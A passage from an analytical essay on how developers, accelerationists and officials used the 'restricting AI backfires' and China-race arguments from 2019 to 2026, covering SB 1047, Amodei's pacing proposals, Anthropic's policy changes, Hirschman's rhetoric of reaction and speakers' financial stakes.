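Another proposal, "mutual assured AI malfunction" by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, relies on sabotage. Each power would be ready to disable any project close to superintelligence, by hacking if possible and with missiles as a last resort. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this might buy time. But if developers secured their computers well enough to stop hackers, only missiles would remain, and a government might fire them at a data centre it had wrongly identified. Sabotage also wouldn't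 stop researchers from finding more efficient methods, so small projects might eventually become dangerous.

Agreements can create an authoritarian risk too. Caplan warned that exaggerated fears of doom could be used to justify a world government, which might then turn totalitarian. In a post on Econlib (2008), he added that nuclear war was the only danger in the book that gave him pause, so he probably did not think the danger from AI justified that risk. But a treaty that lets each country's inspectors visit the other's data centres leaves both governments in place, and their citizens can still compare them with foreign countries. A world agency that owned all the advanced chips would come much closer to what he feared.

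## How developers and accelerationists have used the argument since 2023

The claim that restricting AI backfires predates any proposal for a treaty with China, and the people who first made it hardly mentioned catastrophe. In 2019 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, published a report on ten ways the precautionary principle holds back AI. Nine are ordinary losses such as slower development, higher prices, weaker growth and worse products. The tenth is a loss of competitiveness and national security, particularly for countries competing with China. Daniel Castro, who co-wrote the report, said that "speculative concerns" should not hold back concrete benefits.

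ITIF did want some rules. It asked governments to make companies accountable for their algorithms and to help workers who have to change jobs. But its list covers only the downsides of precaution, so nobody could use it to judge whether a particular restriction prevents more harm than it causes.

Adam Thierer's 2022 essay for the Technology Liberation Front is more careful, and the countervailing risk it describes is lost learning. He argues that engineers find faults by building things and watching them fail, so a rule against building something also stops them from finding and fixing its faults. He adds that officials who regulate in advance miss the harms nobody predicted, and that their rules become outdated. He cites a Deloitte survey that found 68 per cent of American federal regulations had never been updated.

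Thierer also allows extreme controls for harms that are, for example, irreversible, catastrophic or highly probable, and he thinks autonomous weapons already qualify. This is close to Sunstein's exception for catastrophe. Thierer expected most AI failures to be mundane, a common view in 2022.

### Replies to the pause letter

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The signatories, who included Elon Musk and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the labs would not agree quickly.

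Critics of the letter objected for different reasons. The computer scientist Andrew Ng said that a pause would delay useful work in education, health care and food, and that governments would set a terrible precedent by stopping a technology they didn't understand. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, said a six-month pause would "simply benefit China". He wanted companies to agree on guardrails instead. A worldwide pause would have met Schmidt's objection, but it would still have delayed the work Ng described.

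OpenAI had published a third reason a month before the letter, in "Planning for AGI and Beyond". Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, argued there that it was safer for powerful AI to arrive early, because there would be less spare computing power in the world and AI would therefore improve more gradually. This is the hardware overhang argument again, used here to support faster development.

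A year later the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Altman was trying to raise trillions of dollars to expand the world's production of chips. OpenAI could reply that chips in constant use leave no overhang. But the 2023 argument depended on how much computing power exists when powerful AI arrives, and Altman's plan would have increased that amount, so anyone mainly worried about an overhang had a reason to oppose it.

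### Andreessen's two essays

Accelerationists want AI to advance as fast as possible. The best-known statements of their view come from Marc Andreessen, whose venture capital firm invests in AI companies. In "Why AI Will Save the World" (June 2023), he called the idea that AI will decide to kill humanity a "category error", because AI is mathematics and code that people build, own and control. He also complained that people who believe in this danger could not state a testable hypothesis. He took other dangers, such as criminals using AI, more seriously, but thought existing laws and AI-assisted defences could deal with them.

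He then said the greatest risk was that China would achieve global dominance in AI and the West would not. He thought the Chinese Communist Party saw AI as a means of controlling its population and meant to spread that system around the world. He borrowed Ronald Reagan's summary of his Cold War strategy, "We win, they lose," and called for Western companies to develop AI as fast as they could.

In "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto" (October 2023), Andreessen emphasized a different countervailing risk, that slowing AI would lead to deaths AI could have prevented. He called such deaths "a form of murder". He also listed the precautionary principle among his enemies and blamed it for the West's failure to build more nuclear power.

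The nuclear example has some force, as Sunstein's point about coal shows. But the claim about murder depends on counting only the deaths caused by delay. If a legislator who delays a cure is responsible for the patients who die waiting, then a developer who rushes out a dangerous model is responsible for the people it kills. Andreessen avoids this conclusion by treating deaths caused by AI as very unlikely, but how likely they are is the point in dispute.

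### The fight over SB 1047

The first big test of these arguments against a specific bill came in California's legislature. SB 1047 would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan and keep the ability to shut a model down, and the state could have sued them if their lack of care caused a disaster.

In August 2024 OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to State Senator Scott Wiener to oppose his California AI safety bill, SB 1047. Kwon said the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state, and that the federal government should regulate frontier models because they affect national security. Wiener replied that the bill applied to any company doing business in California, so a developer could not avoid it by moving to another state.

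That answered the claim about departing engineers well. The claim about federal rules was reasonable in principle, but no federal bill was close to passing. Two former OpenAI employees pointed out that Altman had repeatedly called for regulation. In May 2023 he had suggested to a Senate committee that an agency license the most capable models, which would have been a much stronger restriction than SB 1047.

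Anthropic had criticised an earlier version of the bill. After the legislature amended it, Amodei wrote to the governor that its benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though he was not certain. He listed his remaining concerns, including the chance that officials would overreach.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September. The main risk he saw in it was a "false sense of security", because it covered only the most expensive models and smaller ones might turn out to be just as dangerous. He also thought it might hold back useful innovation.

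A false sense of security is a real countervailing risk if people take fewer precautions because of the rule. Newsom gave no evidence that they would. His complaint that the bill missed some dangerous models was also a reason to extend it, but he thought its approach was wrong. He also saw a risk in doing nothing, and wrote that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. A year later he signed the milder SB 53.

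### Amodei's buffer

Amodei set out his own version of the argument about rivals in "Machines of Loving Grace" (October 2024). To prevent an authoritarian lead in AI, he proposed that a coalition of democracies secure its chip supply, develop AI quickly and keep chips from its adversaries, then share the benefits with countries that joined it.

A few months later, in an interview with ChinaTalk, Amodei applied this to regulation. Opponents of American safety bills had argued that China would jump ahead if the United States slowed itself down. Amodei called that argument "absolutely correct" but did not conclude that the United States should leave AI alone. He wanted export controls to give the country a lead, because neither side would dare to stop if the two were evenly matched. With a two-year lead, he suggested, Americans might use six months to make sure that their own models were safe.

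He was looking for a risk-superior option, because widening the gap by developing AI faster would leave less time to be careful. He admitted the plan might be futile.

The United States never had the two-year lead in his example. Its present lead is about seven months, and if it used a quarter of that, as in his example, it could slow down for less than two months. His reasoning therefore supports a short slowdown rather than none, and this limit applies only when one country slows down alone. In the same interview he said that a law could bind all the Western companies, but that he was sceptical of cooperation with China. He thought that only a truly convincing demonstration of danger to civilisation could persuade two superpowers to stop. He said that producing one should be the "number one task" of people who wanted a pause.

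### Washington in 2025

In February 2025 Vice-President J. D. Vance told a summit in Paris that the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". He said this did not mean dropping every safety concern, but that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. He also suggested that when a big established company asks for safety rules, officials should consider whether the rules would benefit the public or the company. His second countervailing risk was that safety rules would concentrate the industry by protecting the largest companies from competitors.

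The White House then asked for advice on a national plan for AI. OpenAI's submission in March asked for relief from state laws in return for companies' voluntary cooperation with the federal government. It also asked for the right to train models on copyrighted work. If Chinese developers could use that work and American developers could not, OpenAI wrote, the race was "effectively over".

This use stretches the argument about rivals the furthest. Novelists who want payment for their books are asserting ordinary property rights and are not trying to prevent loss of control. But any rule that costs a company money or data slows it a little, so its lobbyists can say the rule helps China. Qian calls this collection of claims the "but China" bundle, and warns that the goal of getting ahead first could become a permanent "cudgel" against regulating the speed of AI.

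The administration's July plan, "Winning the Race", proposed steering federal money for AI away from states with burdensome rules. 80,000 Hours quotes David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, saying that America was only six to nine months ahead, so "every month counts". Alexander's estimates suggest that testing would delay the leader by three days, which would hardly threaten its lead even if Sacks was right about the size of that lead.

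The plan was less one-sided than its title. The administration also wanted research into how models work internally, tests of frontier models for national security dangers, and checks on orders for synthetic DNA that someone might use to make a pathogen. Officials evidently believed that America could bear the burden of these restrictions and safety measures.

In May the House of Representatives passed a much broader measure, a provision in its budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their own AI laws for ten years. Supporters, led in the Senate by Ted Cruz, said that 50 sets of rules would slow American companies and help China win. Many Republican governors and state attorneys general opposed it. Amodei also opposed it in the *New York Times*, because Congress was not offering federal rules to replace the state ones. On 1 July the Senate removed the provision by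 99 votes to 1.

The vote does not show that legislators rejected the argument about China. Much of the opposition concerned state laws that protect children, or musicians whose voices AI can copy, and a legislator could vote to keep those laws and still accept that frontier rules help rivals. In December Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

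### Anthropic's two changes of mind

Anthropic accepted more of the argument in February 2026. Since 2023 its Responsible Scaling Policy had included a promise to stop developing stronger models if it did not have adequate safeguards. The version that took effect on 24 February dropped the promise. Semafor and the newsletter Transformer reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

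Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, defended the change to *Time* by saying that stopping wouldn't help anyone if competitors were racing ahead. That might well be true, but the new condition, that the company pause only when it has a significant lead, is hard to meet. Amodei wrote later that year that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company with this condition might therefore never pause, and it would be least likely to do so in a close race, when developers have the most reason to skip precautions.

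A law binding every American developer would remove this problem within the United States. Amodei asked in June for mandatory tests of how models might contribute to cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control or automated research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

In September he went further. Amodei wrote that the industry must slow the rate at which models improve, partly because of the attack on Hugging Face. He feared that in 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over the whole internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He proposed three steps:

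1. Outside evaluators would work inside each frontier company, with much the same access as employees. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with help from governments where the law forbids competitors to coordinate.
3. Democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance.

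Amodei counted risks on both sides. Not building AI, he wrote, would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers, while building it too fast was reckless. He kept the argument about China but changed its role. In passages that Qian quotes, he says that the lead limits how far democracies can slow down, and that if they slow by more than this, Chinese projects will pull ahead. In 2025 opponents of safety bills had treated any loss of lead as a reason to reject a rule. Amodei now treated the lead as a budget, and an American slowdown that cost less than the whole of it was affordable. (ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* supports this, with estimates of how much different slowdowns would cost.)

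### Support from rivals, refusal from Trump

Altman and Musk backed Amodei's call to slow AI development on the day he published it (Murphy 2026, *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*). Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind followed. Altman also promised to let independent evaluators into OpenAI, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

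Trump refused, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". *Who gets to set AI's speed?* in The New Indian Express reports that he also called fear of AI a "hoax". He asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. His Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that if China got ahead, "nothing else would matter".

Bessent's sentence rules out weighing one risk against another. If nothing else matters once China leads, then loss of control doesn't matter either, though it would kill Americans as surely as a war would. Taken literally, his sentence treats an authoritarian lead as infinitely bad, which is how Taleb and his co-authors treat ruin.

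Some commentators used Amodei's own argument against him. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, agreed with Trump's instinct. Beijing did not see the plan as a gift, and Amodei had also asked Washington to stop sales of powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China and to crack down on smuggling. Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, reports the Chinese commerce ministry's response, and the Chinese newspaper *Global Times* said that Amodei wanted to preserve an American monopoly.

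The two complaints point to a difficulty in the plan. The New Indian Express says Amodei wants the United States to slow down and widen its lead at the same time. The article cites a model of a race between two powers in which the follower stops sprinting once it fears catastrophe more, while cutting off its chips doesn't change its aim. Amodei gave three paragraphs to chips and one sentence to sharing information about accidents with Beijing. Export controls may still slow a follower that has no wish to stop, so the difficulty is a reason to supplement them rather than abandon them.

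At the end of September, Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on superintelligence. Amodei says it encouraged companies across the industry to take steps like his first one. The White House also agreed with Beijing to set up a hotline for reporting AI accidents. Trump had refused to slow AI down, but he had accepted some measures that would barely slow it.

### The proposals of 30 November

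Democrats, who were keener on legislation, then did well in the midterm elections, which made it more likely. On 30 November, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that stopping or pausing AI was still "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons were that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that the benefits are great, and that he believes developers can build it safely. He also said that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise.

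He asked Congress for risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators, a limit on AI's role in building its successors, and pacing. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reports that the government could halt the development of a model too powerful to contain easily, and that developers would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using their latest models to train later ones. He also backed three bills to tighten export controls, which legislators were negotiating to add to a defence bill that had to pass by the end of the year.

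Anthropic took some steps on its own. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company had put off the first stage of training its next model until at least January. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model in research to improve its successors.

The 14 days are between a sixth and a quarter of the wait that Amodei wants the law to impose on everyone. Because the law would also apply to Anthropic, he is not asking more of his competitors than of his own company. The difference is about what one would expect if waiting alone hurts a company more than waiting when its competitors must wait too.

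OpenAI made a similar argument on the same day. In an essay, Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, called for limits on how far AI may surpass people, with new safeguards before each increase in capability (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). They wanted common standards so that a company that takes time to secure its models would not lose out to faster competitors. OpenAI said its own pause in September had put it at a competitive disadvantage.

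In 2024 OpenAI cited competition as a reason to reject a California bill, and in 2026 it cited competition as a reason for rules that bind everyone. The side effect is the same in both cases, and it counts against restricting only some competitors and in favour of extending the restriction to the rest.

In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues that Amodei's reasoning has a gap. The danger of an authoritarian lead is a reason against an American pause that China doesn't join, but Amodei doesn't say whether he would want a pause that included every country. If he wouldn't, his objection must rest on the benefits of AI and on his confidence that developers can make it safe, and Mowshowitz can't find an explanation of that confidence in Amodei's essay.

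### Which catastrophes count as speculative

Some of these speakers weighed the danger they wanted to dismiss much more readily than others. Amodei considered both sides throughout, as did Newsom when he vetoed SB 1047. Thierer allowed for the possibility of catastrophe but gave most of his attention to lost innovation. Vance acknowledged safety in one sentence, while Bessent and Andreessen treated an authoritarian lead in AI as outweighing everything else.

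Andreessen is the clearest case of a double standard. He rejected the danger from AI because nobody could test it, then asked readers to accept that China would use AI to dominate the world, which nobody can test in advance either. The claim about China does have some evidence behind it. The Chinese government uses AI for repression in Xinjiang and has said that it wants to lead the world in AI, while no AI system has tried to disempower humanity. But this evidence supports only the first steps of the argument, and the step from a Chinese lead to lasting rule over the world is about as conjectural as the later steps of Carlsmith's argument. Bauschard calls the case for the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated".

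This criticism doesn't apply to ITIF's version of the argument, since lost competitiveness is an ordinary harm with many precedents. But ITIF's version is a weaker argument against precaution, because a government might accept slightly higher prices or weaker exports to avoid even a small chance of catastrophe.

Amodei never called loss of control speculative, but in 2025 he too required more evidence for some risks than for others. He said the arguments for catastrophe were nowhere near strong enough to make the superpowers stop, but he was already basing his policy on a Chinese lead that had not happened. He could defend this, because export controls are a less burdensome precaution than a worldwide halt and so need less evidence. By September 2026 he had new evidence about AI from the break-in at Hugging Face, and he changed his mind about the pace of AI development. Anthropic has continued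 to argue in its publications that democracies must lead.

Supporters of a halt can make the same mistake in reverse. A campaigner who accepts a credible story as enough evidence for loss of control can't consistently demand proof that China would keep racing, or dismiss a war over chips as far-fetched just because it hasn't happened.

### Hirschman on arguments against reform

The economist Albert Hirschman studied this style of argument in *The Rhetoric of Reaction* (1991). He looked at 200 years of opposition to reform, from the French Revolution through voting rights to the welfare state, and found that opponents kept returning to three claims:

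| Hirschman's name | The claim | A version about AI |
|---|---|---|
| Perversity | The reform will worsen the problem it is meant to solve | A pause will cause a sudden, more dangerous jump when it ends |
| Futility | The reform will change nothing | China will build the same model anyway |
| Jeopardy | The reform will endanger something already won | Safety rules will cost America its lead |

Hirschman noticed that opponents of welfare, for example, often said that helping the poor creates more poverty. He thought reforms do sometimes backfire, but much less often than such critics claimed. He thought the argument appeals to people partly because it is neat, makes the reformer look naive and the critic clever, and resembles the old story of pride followed by punishment. He also pointed out that unintended effects can be good, which Rascoff and Revesz later documented for regulation.

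He observed that the first two claims are hard to reconcile. A reform that makes things much worse has a large effect, so it isn't futile. In the AI debate, the two claims can be consistent when they concern different things. An American pause might not prevent a dangerous model from being built but still change which country builds it. But a critic who says that Chinese labs will carry on as before can't also blame a pause for a worldwide overhang, because those labs would be using up their share of it.

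Hirschman then found that reformers have stock claims too. One is that disaster is imminent unless people act now, which leaves out the dangers of acting. He thought the debate would improve if both sides accepted that there are "dangers and risks in both action and inaction", and that neither side can be as certain about them as it claims. Amodei's September essay meets this standard better than Andreessen's manifesto does. The signatories of the pause letter don't meet it especially well, because they said little about the possible downsides of a pause.

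An argument isn't false just because it belongs to a familiar type. Someone who said in 1920 that banning alcohol would enrich gangsters was making a claim of perversity, and was right. Hirschman's history is a reason to ask for evidence about the particular case, as Graham and Wiener do.

### Speakers with something to sell

Nearly everyone in this debate had money at stake. Andreessen's firm invests in AI start-ups, OpenAI faced the cost of complying with SB 1047, and Anthropic would gain from export controls that weaken Chinese competitors. Andreessen himself warned about financial motives in 2023, borrowing the economist Bruce Yandle's phrase "bootleggers and Baptists", which refers to the smugglers who profited from bans on alcohol and the sincere believers who supported them. He thought some executives who warned about AI were bootleggers who wanted licensing rules to keep out competitors.

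Amodei's proposals have drawn the same accusation. Anthropic went public two weeks before his second essay, and The Business Times calls the offering the biggest in history. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) argues that the outside evaluators would come from a network of organisations funded by Anthropic and its friends, which would in effect give him control of his competitors. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, thinks Amodei is sincere but says each of his proposals benefits Anthropic, and that he wasn't worried enough to delay the company's stock market listing.

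Karpf's best point is about the evaluators' independence. He expects evaluators who earn far less than the company's engineers to apply for jobs there, and those the company pays as much as its own staff depend on it. He notes that supervisors work inside banks because the government requires it. Mowshowitz, who admired the original commitment, thinks the companies have already limited evaluators' access to protect trade secrets. These reasons for a legislature to choose and pay the evaluators would hold even if Amodei had no shares to sell.

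A speaker with a stake in the outcome can still be right. If a drug company says that a competitor's drug causes strokes, a regulator should look at the patients rather than take the company's word. Similarly, a legislator can check what a rule would cost, how far behind Chinese labs are and how long defenders need to fix flaws, without trusting OpenAI or Anthropic. The speaker's interest matters more when only the speaker has the evidence. Outsiders could not easily tell in 2024 how hard SB 1047 would be for OpenAI to follow, or in 2026 how much safety work Anthropic would do in its extra six weeks.

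A company that asks for rules on others but accepts none itself gives people little reason to believe it, and they have more reason if it makes a real sacrifice. Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" in such a close race, and said that no security incident had prompted it. The delay is modest beside the slowdown he wants from the whole industry, and Anthropic's stock rose by more than 10 per cent on the day he announced it. Investors may have had other reasons to buy that day, including reports that Anthropic was about to announce a result in cryptography, so the rise doesn't show that the delay was no sacrifice.
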